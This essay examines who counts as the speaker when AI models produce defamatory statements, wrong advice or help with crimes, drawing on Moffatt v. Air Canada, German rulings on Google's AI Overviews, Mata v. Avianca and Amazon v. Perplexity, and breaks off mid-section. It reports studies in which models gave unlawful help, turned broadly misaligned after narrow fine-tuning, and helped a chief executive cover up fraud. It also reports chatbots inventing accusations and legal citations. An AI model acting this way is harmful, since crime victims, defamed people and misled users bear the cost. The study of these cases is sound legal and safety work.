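# Who Is the Speaker When an AI Model Writes Incitement or Unlawful Advice

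## The parties, the kinds of unlawful output and what it means to be the speaker

Large language models are computer programs that generate text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. Some of that text, such as a false accusation or instructions for a crime, would get a human author into legal trouble. The law on such words developed around people who write, print or repeat statements, and it usually applies only if a person did so with a certain state of mind. When a model generates the words, lawyers and philosophers disagree about who that person is, and some doubt that there is one. The answer affects whom an injured person can sue and whether a prosecutor can charge anyone.

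Suppose a procurement manager whose company is bidding for a public contract uses an AI assistant. The company that trained the underlying model is the developer, the software firm that built the assistant on that model and sells it is the deployer, the manager is the user, and the text he gets back is the output. In version A, he asks for a plan to bribe the official who will award the contract, and the output provides one. In version B, he asks only how to win the contract, and the output proposes the bribe. If he goes through with it, the official receives the same offer in both versions, but the criminal idea comes from the manager in version A and from the output in version B.

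### Who contributes what

The developer's part begins with training. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) describes how a model learns to predict the next word from text that developers gather from the web and elsewhere. There is too much of this text for anyone to check by hand, and it is bound to include accounts of bribery. But the output need not copy any of them. An early version of ChatGPT falsely stated that Lemley, a law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, most likely because he writes about trade secret law and the model connected his name with the offence.

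Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They often pay contractors to write good replies, and they also teach the model to decline some requests at this stage. But Henderson and colleagues point out that a model that follows instructions better also follows harmful instructions better.

The developer's choices at these stages make a large difference in version A. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested ten widely used models on 5,747 unlawful requests, which were built from Chinese and American court judgments and covered 269 types of offence. GPT-4o gave unlawful help in about 43% of cases in both countries. On the American requests, the share of replies that gave no such help ranged from 25% for one model to 85% for another. Developers have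 since replaced most of these models, so the rates are out of date. The wide variation between models is the more durable finding, and it means that whether the manager gets his plan depends heavily on which developer's model the software firm licensed.

Version B looks less natural, since assistants do not normally suggest crimes in answer to business questions, but two experiments show how it could happen. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. On a selected set of harmless questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers 20% of the time, including some illegal advice, while the original model never did. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent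 Misalignment*, got a similar effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the fine-tuned model listed robbing a bank first, whereas the original had suggested freelance work.

The experiments show that someone can cause a model to suggest crimes without having written, requested or foreseen any such suggestion. This could be a deployer rather than the developer, because deployers fine-tune models too. The experiments are not evidence that commercial assistants often behave this way, because both teams chose bad training data on purpose, and the second team, at OpenAI, could undo the damage with a few hundred harmless examples.

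The deployer usually also writes standing instructions that the model receives along with each prompt. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, treats a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled as coming from OpenAI, the business that built the application (which OpenAI, confusingly, calls the "developer") or the user. Where they conflict, OpenAI's messages outrank the business's, and the business's outrank the user's. Users may not know that the higher-ranking messages exist. The manager in version B could be using an assistant that the software firm had instructed to put winning above everything else, and he would have no way of telling.

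The effect of such an instruction again depends on the model. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports a simulation in which a chief executive told an AI agent to help cover up fraud and violence, with ten runs for each model. Most models complied. Amazon's Nova 2 complied in all ten runs and Grok-4 in five, while two Claude Sonnet models refused in every run.

A user's prompt can contribute almost nothing to the content of an output, or nearly all of it. Henderson and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary man named Brian Lee. One user asks the model about Lee, and the model generates a claim that he is a robber. Another user asks for and receives a story about a robbery by someone named Brian Lee. The accusation is false in both cases, but the second user asked for fiction and knows the story is fiction. If he forwards it as fact, Henderson and colleagues would hold him responsible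 and not the company. A third user falls between these two by asking for factual support for the claim that Lee committed a particular robbery, and they concede that this case is ambiguous.

OpenAI has a related rule for its models. They may translate or tidy up restricted material that a user has pasted in, on the reasoning that he already has it, but they may not fill its gaps or improve a criminal plan. In Version A, the manager supplies the purpose, but the model breaks this rule by supplying the particulars he lacked.

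Chance also affects what a model writes. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words and the program draws one at random. Nobody chooses the word drawn, but somebody sets the temperature, which controls how far the draw may stray from the likeliest word. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful requests through four small open models, twenty times each, varying the temperature and the random seed. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the result changed between refusal, partial help and full help. Some of that variation was noise in the automated grading, and requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Most requests got the same result every time, but some managers who receive a bribery plan would have been refused had they sent the same request a second later.

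In one of their notes, Henderson and colleagues describe AI systems as possible conduits for the training data, the developer's way of training, and random variation. For the bribery plan, the list should also include the deployer's instructions, the prompt, and the manager's decision about what to do with the text. The plan is only text on his screen until he approaches the official or sends it to a colleague.

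### Four kinds of unlawful output

The bribery plan is help with a crime. Models also generate false statements about people, wrong advice to customers and incitement, and the law requires different things for each. The table outlines these requirements, mostly under American law. Details differ between states and much more between countries.

| Kind of output | What the words must do | Who must receive them | State of mind | Harm |
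|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement about a person (defamation) | Assert something false as fact | Anyone except the person concerned | Actual malice if that person is a public figure; otherwise negligence is generally enough | Damage to reputation |
| Wrong advice to a customer (negligent misrepresentation) | Give false information on which the customer relies | The customer | Negligence | Injury or loss that follows from relying on it |
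| Help with a crime (aiding and abetting) | Assist or encourage; the words may be entirely true | The offender | Knowledge or purpose | Usually a crime that the offender commits or attempts |
| Public incitement | Urge unlawful acts or, in many countries, hatred | Usually a crowd or the public | Intent, in American law | In American law, a likely and imminent unlawful act, whether or not it happens |

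Negligence means a failure to take reasonable care. Actual malice means knowing that a statement is false, or recklessly disregarding whether it is, and has little to do with malice in the ordinary sense.

In defamation law, to "publish" a statement is to communicate it to anyone other than the person it concerns, so a private individual can be a publisher as well as a newspaper. If Brian Lee asks a chatbot about himself and it falsely says he is a robber, nobody has defamed him yet. If his landlord asks and gets the same answer, the law can treat the claim as published. A landlord who passes it on publishes it again. A private chat can therefore be enough for defamation, as it can for help with a crime. Public incitement is much less likely to occur in a private chat and will mostly arise when a user posts the output.

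Henderson and colleagues call the case law on wrong advice mixed. A federal appeals court held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not liable for presenting a deadly species as edible. But California's Supreme Court allowed a student to sue the former employers of a school administrator who had assaulted her, because they had given him misleadingly good references. The difference may be that the encyclopedia was written for the general public, while the references were about one man and served one decision, whether to hire him. A chatbot's reply to one customer about his own problem seems closer to the references.

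Accuracy is no defence for helping with a crime, and a workable bribery plan is worse than an unworkable one. OpenAI forbids its models to facilitate unlawful conduct (version A) or encourage it (version B), but concedes that the models in use do not yet fully match the document that sets these rules. OpenAI already treats the output as somebody's stance when it says that a model should refuse a user who reveals a criminal purpose because helping him would be an implicit endorsement.

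The column on state of mind is the most difficult. Lawyers call the state of mind that a crime requires *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind", and many civil wrongs have a counterpart. Henderson and colleagues say that AI "doesn't 'intend' anything" and that looking for a state of mind in the software is largely fruitless. That leaves the user and the staff of the developer and deployer. The staff know in a general way that models generate harmful text, but they know nothing about this conversation. In version A the user has the required state of mind, because the manager wants the bribe from the start. In version B, quite possibly nobody intends a bribe when the words appear on the screen. Henderson and colleagues accept that some harmful output may leave nobody liable.

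Even when every element of a wrong is present, intermediary immunity may block the claim by protecting those who carry other people's content from liability for it. The best-known example is Section 230 of the American Communications Decency Act, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It does not bar federal criminal prosecutions. If the manager had found his bribery plan in another member's post on a discussion forum, the forum could normally invoke Section 230 against a civil suit. The rule fits a model's output badly. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of roleplay on the chatbot service Character.AI, contrasts traditional platforms, which host what their users create, with generative platforms, which create the risky content themselves.

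### Authorship, liability and blame

"Who is the speaker?" can mean who wrote the words, who is legally liable for them, or who is morally to blame for them. The answers often differ even when no machine is involved. A minister has to answer for a sentence that a speechwriter wrote. A newspaper can be liable for a libel in a reader's letter, and an employer may have to pay for an employee's careless statement even if the employer did nothing wrong.

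People who work with AI seem to make these distinctions on their own. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026) reports a study by Seo, Deldari and Mentis in which 30 participants considered software written with varying amounts of AI help. The more the AI contributed, the less the participants felt the code was theirs, but their willingness to answer for it once it was in use hardly changed. The essay also cites work by Draxler and colleagues in which people who used AI to generate prose felt little ownership of the text but still publicly declared themselves its authors. These findings concern people's feelings about fairly innocent material, and few people will want to claim authorship of unlawful output such as a bribery plan.

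Companies try to settle part of the matter by contract. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) documents that OpenAI's terms assign its rights in the output to the user, and that providers commonly make users responsible for what they do with it. Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, requires users to cover its losses from certain claims, including those that arise when a user breaks the law. Such terms can decide which party reimburses the other and who owns the text, though a person can own a text without being its author. They cannot bind Brian Lee or a prosecutor, because neither agreed to them.

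*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) sets out an argument by Porsdam Mann and colleagues that a person who writes with AI help can be blamed if things go wrong but does not earn matching praise if they go well. On that view, the manager in version A is fully to blame for a plan of which he may not have written a word. In version B, if he is appalled and closes the window, a text proposing a crime still exists, but it is hard to name anyone who has done wrong, except perhaps whoever built or configured the assistant.

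Ordinary users disagree about who is responsible for manipulative chatbot output. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) asked participants about a scenario in which a chatbot's reasoning was opaque, and 13 held the model itself responsible, 11 the company and 2 the user.

Lawyers and philosophers have defended versions of all three answers and added a fourth. One view is that the company speaks, because a business that sets up a model to talk to people makes the output its own statement. Another is that the user is the author, because he sets the purpose and uses the model as a writing instrument. A third is that nobody speaks and the output is a product that may be defective. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026), drawing on the legal scholars Kaminski and Jones, contrasts this approach with treating AI as a speaker that free-speech law protects. The fourth is that the machine itself speaks.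 Air Canada came close to this view when it argued that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and Florida's attorney general entertained it when he said that ChatGPT would be facing murder charges if it were a person (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026).

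## The view that the company speaks through its model

On the view that the company speaks through its model, the model's output is the company's own statement, just as a bank's letter counts as the bank's statement even if a clerk wrote it. The interest rate on the bank's website also counts as the bank's statement, though a program may have calculated it without anyone at the bank looking at it. The law can attribute the model's words to the business that offers them even if the model means nothing by them, just as it attributes a printed form to the business that issues it.

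A business that uses a chatbot where it could have employed trained staff expects to gain by it, so it seems fair that the business should also bear the cost of the chatbot's mistakes. It built or chose the system, and it can change the system or switch it off, which a person harmed by the output cannot do. The strongest argument for treating the company as the speaker is that it puts the output under its own name, often above everything else on the page, and invites people to rely on it instead of looking further. It would be strange if the company could profit from that trust and then disown the text whenever the trust proved misplaced.

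### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known application of this view is a small claim over an airline ticket, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt looked for a flight on the website of Air Canada, which offers reduced bereavement fares. According to the website's chatbot, a passenger could buy a ticket first and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Moffatt did so, but the airline's employees then said that it does not grant the reduction retroactively. Moffatt claimed the C$880 difference between the two fares.

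Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. The tribunal read this as suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, so the case's famous argument is partly the tribunal's reconstruction. The airline's own version was hardly better, since companies are normally liable for what their agents and employees tell customers.

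Low and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email exchange between two law professors, quote paragraph 27 of the decision, where the tribunal called Air Canada's argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal said that a chatbot may be interactive but is still part of the website, and that Air Canada is "responsible for all the information on its website", whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

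That settled whose statement it was, but Moffatt also had to prove the five elements of negligent misrepresentation. First, the airline must have owed Moffatt a duty of care, and the tribunal found one in the relationship between a business and its customer. Second, the statement must have been untrue or misleading, and the airline's actual rule was the opposite of what the chatbot had said. Third, the airline must have been negligent in making the statement. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate, though the tribunal had no evidence about how the airline had built or tested it. Fourth, Moffatt must have relied on the statement reasonably. Air Canada objected that the chatbot's reply had linked to another page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against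 another. Fifth, the reliance must have caused a loss, and the tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare.

The airline also invoked the terms of its tariff, but it never filed them, so this defence failed too. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision carries little weight as precedent because the tribunal handles small claims and its rulings do not bind courts. Hedley calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem only superficially, and the airline's failure to give reasons left the tribunal with little to analyse. The chatbot was probably not a large language model. Moffatt used it in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most such programs picked from replies that staff had written in advance. If someone at Air Canada wrote the sentence about the 90 days, it is easy to say that Air Canada spoke.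 Low thinks a company should expect to be liable for misrepresentations whether its program is predictable or random, but the tribunal did not have to decide that.

### The Munich judgment on AI Overviews

In LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court (*Landgericht*, or LG) had to decide whether Google was the speaker of text that no employee had written. The case concerned Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes the falsehood in the case as ordinary but the court's theory of liability as far from ordinary.

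The claimants were two Munich publishers. In January 2026 a search for the name of their online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, returned an overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. The overview listed features of the alleged scam, such as luring customers into subscriptions and changing names to avoid being traced, and ended with advice for victims. A second search six days later produced a similar text. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that was about somebody else and did not mention the publishers. The publishers complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February and then through its online form, but a search on 10 February still returned much the same accusations.

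German courts can order a person to stop violating someone's rights even if that person was not at fault. They distinguish between a direct interferer, who causes the violation, and an indirect interferer, who contributes to someone else's violation and has more limited duties. A search engine operator's status depends on whether it merely helps users find other people's pages or has adopted the content as its own. Google argued that it was at most an indirect interferer, but the Munich court held that it was a direct one because the overviews were Google's own content.

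The trade news site PPC Land finds three grounds for this in the judgment. The overviews used wording and headings that none of the linked pages contained. They answered the user's question with a "Yes", grouped the accusations and recommended what to do. The court attributed the result to Google because Google had introduced the AI and nobody else could influence its algorithms.

The second ground, which the court stressed most, was that the overviews contained claims found in none of the linked pages. No page connected the publishers with the disreputable firms that the overviews named, and none accused them of constantly changing names, so the pages' writers had not made these claims.

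The third ground was the victims' position. They could not sue the people who wrote the linked pages over claims those people had never made. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a false claim that took some work to disprove.

The second ground is the most persuasive, but the first covers more cases. Some of the accusations, for instance that the publishers ignored letters and did not unlock digital content customers had paid for, may well have come from customer reviews. The court held that Google had adopted even these, because the overview had reworded them. On that reasoning, a company can be liable for a fair paraphrase of someone else's false accusation. The third ground is a good reason to make somebody liable, but it does not show that Google said anything. A rule about defective products could also create liability.

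#### The earlier search-engine cases

Google relied on two judgments of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2018 that court had refused to make search engines check the pages they list. It reasoned that people could not make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that an operator cannot easily investigate what a page says because it has no contact with whoever wrote it. An operator has to act only after a specific complaint about an obvious violation. The Munich judges replied that people can do without AI Overviews, because the links already guide them through the flood of data, and that Google can check an overview without contacting anyone, by comparing it with the pages on which it draws. This comparison works well for invented claims, but if a linked page itself contains the false accusation, it only confirms that the overview matches its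 source.

The 2013 judgment on autocomplete was a harder precedent to set aside. The Federal Court had held Google responsible in principle for the search terms its program suggests, but required it to act only once it knew of a possible violation. The Munich court distinguished that case by reasoning that autocomplete offers the user a question, whereas an overview gives an answer.

The court then hedged by saying that a duty to check an overview might also arise only after a complaint. It left the point open because nobody disputed that the publishers had complained, but it refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. A newspaper that prints a false accusation in its own words can be liable before anyone complains. If Google doesn't have to check an overview until someone complains, then "own content" means something weaker for an AI Overview than for a newspaper article.

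Google also lost the hosting privilege of the EU's Digital Services Act, which protects services that store information for their users, because the overviews were its own content. A similar question arises under Section 230 in the United States.

#### Checking the links, and the word "provider"

Google also argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI-generated text blindly. The court relied on press law in its reply. German courts have long recognised that some readers look only at the front page, and a newspaper is liable for a false headline that makes sense on its own even if the article corrects it. The overviews also made sense on their own, and nothing in them suggested that they might be unreliable. The court added that if everyone treated overviews as unreliable and checked every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it. Google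 had no good answer to this argument, which again rests on how the overviews are presented. It is less clear how the court would have ruled if they had carried a prominent warning.

When the court attributed the overviews to Google, it called the company their "provider", including in the sense of the EU's AI Act. The Act defines a provider, roughly, as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The court was only borrowing the term, since it had already found that the Act gave the publishers no claim of their own, only the option of complaining to a regulator. The term adds little support for the attribution. The Act identifies providers in order to give them duties concerning the system, such as documentation, and a company can have all those duties without being the author of what the system generates. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines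 Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that the EU's code of practice on labelling AI-generated content does not treat providers as authors of every output either.

#### An opinion that nobody holds

The court classed the main accusation, that the shop was known for dubious practices, as an opinion because it mixed fact with evaluation. German law protects even unreasonable opinions, so the court had to weigh Google's freedom of expression against the publishers' reputation. Google lost partly because the opinion rested on the false claim that the shop was connected with the disreputable firms. But the court also gave the opinion less weight because an algorithm had produced it, so it didn't express any person's conviction, and because offering it was mainly a commercial activity.

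The court held Google liable as a speaker but denied it a speaker's full protection. Those holdings can be consistent, since commercial speech often gets less protection. But the court's reason for giving less protection was that nobody held the opinion, which is also the main reason to doubt that anybody expressed it. That reason therefore fits awkwardly with treating Google as a speaker.

The publishers lost on two points. They wanted to stop the claim that they worked with a certain debt collector, but the court did not consider the claim damaging enough to make Google prove it true, and the publishers had offered no evidence that it was false. They also objected to the statement that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way and ran debt collection. The court found this statement in neither overview and called it at most a conclusion that readers might draw. That finding is hard to follow,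 because the first overview, reproduced in the judgment, ends with a warning about a known scheme involving both practices, in a sentence about dealings with the shop.

The court ordered Google not to repeat the other accusations or face a fine of up to €250,000 per violation. It awarded no damages, which normally require fault under German law, so it did not have to consider what anyone at Google knew. The order is also preliminary. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reports that Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal and described the case as one about "specific and narrow errors". No ruling on an appeal had appeared by early December 2026. Under German procedure, injunction cases like this one end at the higher regional court, so the Federal Court of Justice can consider the question only if someone brings full proceedings.

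### Other German courts

The Frankfurt Regional Court considered the point before the Munich court did, after plastic surgeons complained about an AI Overview on a medical procedure. On 10 September 2025, it accepted that an objectively incorrect overview could amount to unlawful obstruction under competition law, PPC Land reports. It dismissed the case because the overview, read in full context, was not false. The decision supports liability for overviews in principle, but on a theory about market power that does not require Google to be the speaker.

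The Hamburg Regional Court went further two weeks later. In an order of 23 September 2025 (LG Hamburg, 2025), it barred xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, from repeating a false claim about Campact, the campaigning association that had applied for the order. Grok's own account on the social network X had posted that Campact lived on taxpayers' money. The court held that xAI had adopted the claim by displaying it on the account. The company-speaks view fits this case more easily than the Munich case because the post was public and appeared under the product's name, and anyone scrolling past would have read it as a statement by whoever ran the account.

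A year later, a court in Aachen applied the Munich reasoning to AI Mode, the part of Google's search that works like a chatbot. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes the case of a doctor and former professor. A search for his name and the German word for "suspended" returned a text that attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned a different former professor. He wrote to Google the same day, but Google declined to act, and it did not act on a lawyer's letter either. On 24 September 2026, less than four weeks after he had learned of the text, the court prohibited it. The judges observed that Google could have put the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have identified the statements as false. That seems rather optimistic, since the system had just confused the two men. As in Munich, Google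 had ignored two warnings, so neither case shows whether a German court would hold a company liable for a false output before anyone has complained.

The main decision on the other side, LG Berlin II (2026), came on 1 June, four days after Munich's. A perfume distributor claimed that Google was using its trademarks in AI Overviews and AI Mode answers that listed cheap imitations of its brands. Under EU law, a company uses a trademark only if it controls that use and the mark appears in its own commercial communication. The Berlin court found that neither condition was met. In its view, Google had no decisive influence on what the answers contained, since that depended on what other people had published. It also thought a reasonably attentive user would see the answers as a new format for search results and would not expect Google to be creating its own content. The advertisements for imitation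 perfumes that sometimes appeared above an overview did not change this.

The outcomes can be reconciled. The Berlin case concerned trademarks, and the answers there apparently summarised what the sellers' websites contained, while the Munich overviews included accusations that appeared nowhere else. The perfume distributor had also made clear that it was not complaining about a failure to react to warnings. But the courts' reasons conflict. The Munich judges thought that Google alone controlled the algorithms and that users had no reason to check the answer, whereas the Berlin judges thought that third parties determined the content and that users knew this. If the Berlin account of control were right for all overviews, some third party must have supplied the false link between the publishers and the disreputable firms, but the Munich court found no such party.

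Grünecker nevertheless considers the Berlin approach closer to how AI search works in practice. Search engines have always ranked and organised information automatically, and it is not obvious why doing so in full sentences should make the operator the speaker. The firm also worries that attributing every output to the provider would push companies to block too much. The point about ranking seems weaker than the one about blocking, because a sentence beginning with "Yes" can accuse someone of fraud in a way that a ranked list of links does not.

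### Whether control over a system amounts to saying each sentence

Google decides how its overviews work, but nobody there chose to accuse the publishers of anything. Larsen's experiments with random seeds showed that a company can shape what its model is likely to generate much better than it can control any single output.

Defenders of the view can reply that companies are already responsible for words they did not control. An airline does not listen to every call its staff take, and a newspaper's owner may not read an article before it is printed, yet both are responsible for what is said. In both examples, though, a person chose the words, and the company is responsible for that person's choice. With a model, there may be no such person. The comparison therefore supports making the company liable, but it is less clear that it shows the company has said something.

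Another objection is that if control made the company the speaker, it would be the speaker of the stories and translations its model writes. The company has the same control whether a user asks for facts about Brian Lee or for a story about a robber of that name, but few people would say that it accuses Lee in the story. The same is true of a passage that a user pastes in for translation.

Looking at how the company presents the output gives better results. Google presents an overview as the answer to a factual question, while a company that offers help with fiction does not present the story as a factual report. The airline in *Moffatt* offered its chatbot to customers as a source of information about its fares, which explains why the decision seems right despite its thin reasoning. The drawback is that the result then depends on what users understand. Two German courts disagreed about that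 within a week, over the same product, and neither cited any surveys. The answer could also change as people grow more used to AI or more wary of it.

Even where presentation makes the company the speaker, the company may not be liable. The Munich publishers needed to show only a false and damaging statement to obtain their injunction. The procurement manager's bribery plan could be called the software firm's advice, since the firm offers its assistant as a source of useful business help, but that would not show that the firm had the state of mind the crime requires. American defamation law also takes fault into account. The view that the company speaks is therefore most useful where liability does not depend on what the speaker knew.

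### When developer and deployer are different companies

In all the German cases, one company both developed the model and offered its output to the public. The Munich court could therefore say that Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users and alone influenced its algorithms. The manager's assistant involves two companies, the software firm that offers it and the developer that controls most of how the model works. *Moffatt* does not help much, because the tribunal held Air Canada responsible for the chatbot as its deployer and did not ask whether another firm had built it.

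If the speaker is whoever presents the assistant to the user, then the software firm is the speaker. The manager sees the firm's name on the screen and may not know whose model the assistant uses. The developer has never heard of the manager, just as the developer of an airline's chatbot may know nothing about the airline's fares. The firm also has some control over the assistant and can change supplier. If the firm's standing instructions led the assistant to propose the bribe in version B, it would be odd to treat the developer as the speaker instead of the firm.

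The answer is less attractive when the fault lies in the model. Suppose the false claim about Brian Lee comes from training and appears in every product built on the same model. Each deployer could filter out his name, but only the developer could correct the error at its source. Defamation law allows a statement to have more than one publisher, so a court could hold both companies responsible without deciding which is the real speaker. But it is doubtful that the developer has published anything if another company's product delivered the words under that company's name.

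The label "provider", which the Munich court borrowed from the AI Act, does not resolve this either. Under the Act's definition, the software firm can be the provider of the assistant while the developer is the provider of the underlying model. The Act can allow for both because it divides up duties, as several newer liability statutes do, and no one has to decide whose sentence it was to apply it.

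## The view that the user is the author

On the view that the user is the author, the bribery plan in version A is the manager's because he wanted it. The software firm and the developer could point out that they did not. On this view, the model is a writing instrument, far more capable than a word processor but no different in principle. The user supplies the purpose and judges whether the result is good enough. Nobody else sees the text unless he sends it, and it has no effect unless he acts on it. If he forwards the plan to a colleague, he has told the colleague how to bribe the official, even if he wrote none of the sentences.

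AI companies have an interest in this view because it moves responsibility to their customers. When Amazon sued Perplexity over a browser that can shop for its users, Perplexity relied on this view, arguing that the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by those users (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Outside the industry, EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the same case, agrees that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. The view also fits the invented robbery story about Brian Lee, which harms him only if the user passes it on as fact.

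This view combines the claim that a user becomes the author by prompting with the claim that he becomes the author by adopting the output, for instance by signing or sending it. The law gives a good deal of support to the claim about adoption and very little to the claim about prompting.

### What companies' terms assign to users

OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024 assign the output to the user, but transfer only whatever rights OpenAI has in it, "if any". Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms include a similar assignment with the same qualification. Google's 2024 terms promise only that Google won't claim ownership of original content its services generate. The qualification is there because, under American copyright law, there may be nothing to own.

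OpenAI's terms also require the user to check the output for accuracy and suitability before he uses or shares it. This ties his responsibility to adopting the text, since he cannot check it before it exists. Yet the same terms forbid him to present output as the work of a human. If prompting made the manager the author, he could truthfully say that a human wrote the plan. OpenAI apparently wants users to own the text and answer for it without claiming to have written it. That position is coherent, but it does not treat the user as the author. A company's standard contract is also weak evidence about who speaks, because the company drafts it to protect itself.

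### Lawyers who file invented citations

Courts have had to apply the distinction between writing and adopting many times since *Mata v. Avianca*, the first widely known case of its kind, in 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca in New York over a knee injury. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and the resulting brief cited court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and its answer was yes. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading any of the decisions.

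The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023. He objected that the lawyers had filed the citations without checking them and had then stood by them after the court questioned whether the decisions existed. He saw nothing improper in using AI for research in itself.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions in which a party relied on material that an AI system had made up, includes *Mata*. The database listed 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill (2026), a legal AI vendor, reports that the total had roughly tripled to 2,184 by 10 October 2026, with 1,492 from the United States. These figures include people who represented themselves, so they are not a count of sanctioned lawyers.

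LoDuca neither wrote the citations nor prompted ChatGPT for them, but his signature was enough to make him responsible. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. Judges cannot look up every citation and need to know that somebody has. A company director who signs accounts that the accountants prepared vouches for them in much the same way. The firm in *Mata* signed nothing but had to pay because a firm normally answers for its lawyers. People can therefore be responsible for words they did not write, either because they vouched for them or because they answer for someone who did.

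An unreliable tool does not reduce the user's duty to check its output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found error rates of 17% to 33% even in specialised legal tools that look up real documents before they answer. It also says one American state now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. But if Schwartz had found the invented material and deleted it, no judge would have fined him for prompting it. The sanctions are for the filing, so they support the claim about adoption but do not affect the claim about prompting.

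### Who "accesses" a website when an AI agent does the browsing

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity led to the first federal appeals court ruling on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute, applies to AI agents. The Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation, and also allows civil suits. Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional assistant that can, for example, find a product on Amazon at the user's request. Before the browser's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome, but Perplexity declined to send the identifying signal that would have let Amazon block them. Amazon sued in November 2025 and obtained a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August 2026.

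WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains how the judges determined who was accessing Amazon's servers. They first traced the path of the data. Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. Only the browser, which runs on the user's machine, communicates with Amazon, so Perplexity itself did not access Amazon's servers.

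The judges then considered whether Perplexity had itself accessed Amazon's computers by using the assistant as its tool. Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers played an active part because they directed the assistant's steps. The court answered that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity's servers do not gain access by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The court also found that the assistant could not be the one accessing Amazon. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains, the court read "whoever" to mean a person, and it called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it might be.

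The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals for helping Perplexity get in. The judges stressed that they were deciding only what "access" means under this statute and on these facts, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort. On 18 August, FindLaw notes, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Because the ruling is on a preliminary injunction, it concerns only whether Amazon was likely to win.

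This is the best judicial support for the instrument view, but the court's test gives a different result for an ordinary chatbot. The court identified the user as the actor mainly by asking whose computer contacted Amazon's. A chatbot's words go directly from a company's servers to the reader. By the same test, the company would be addressing the manager when the plan appears on his screen, and the manager would be addressing his colleague when he forwards it. The user is again responsible for what he passes on, but it does not follow that he was the author of what he received.

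The court's distinction may also be hard to maintain. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look more closely at how providers help their users. At some point, which nobody has yet defined, the provider will become the legally relevant actor. Goldman compares the case with an older copyright dispute over a remote video recorder, in which the court held that customers made the copies because they pressed the button. Someone who asks an assistant to buy toilet paper also starts the process, but leaves far more of it to the software.

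### Why prompting has not made users authors in copyright law

In 1884, the US Supreme Court held in a copyright case that Napoleon Sarony was the author of his photograph of Oscar Wilde. The camera had formed the image, but Sarony had chosen the pose, the costume and the lighting. If a model is an instrument like a camera, a user who writes a careful prompt might seem to have an equally good claim to be the author of its output.

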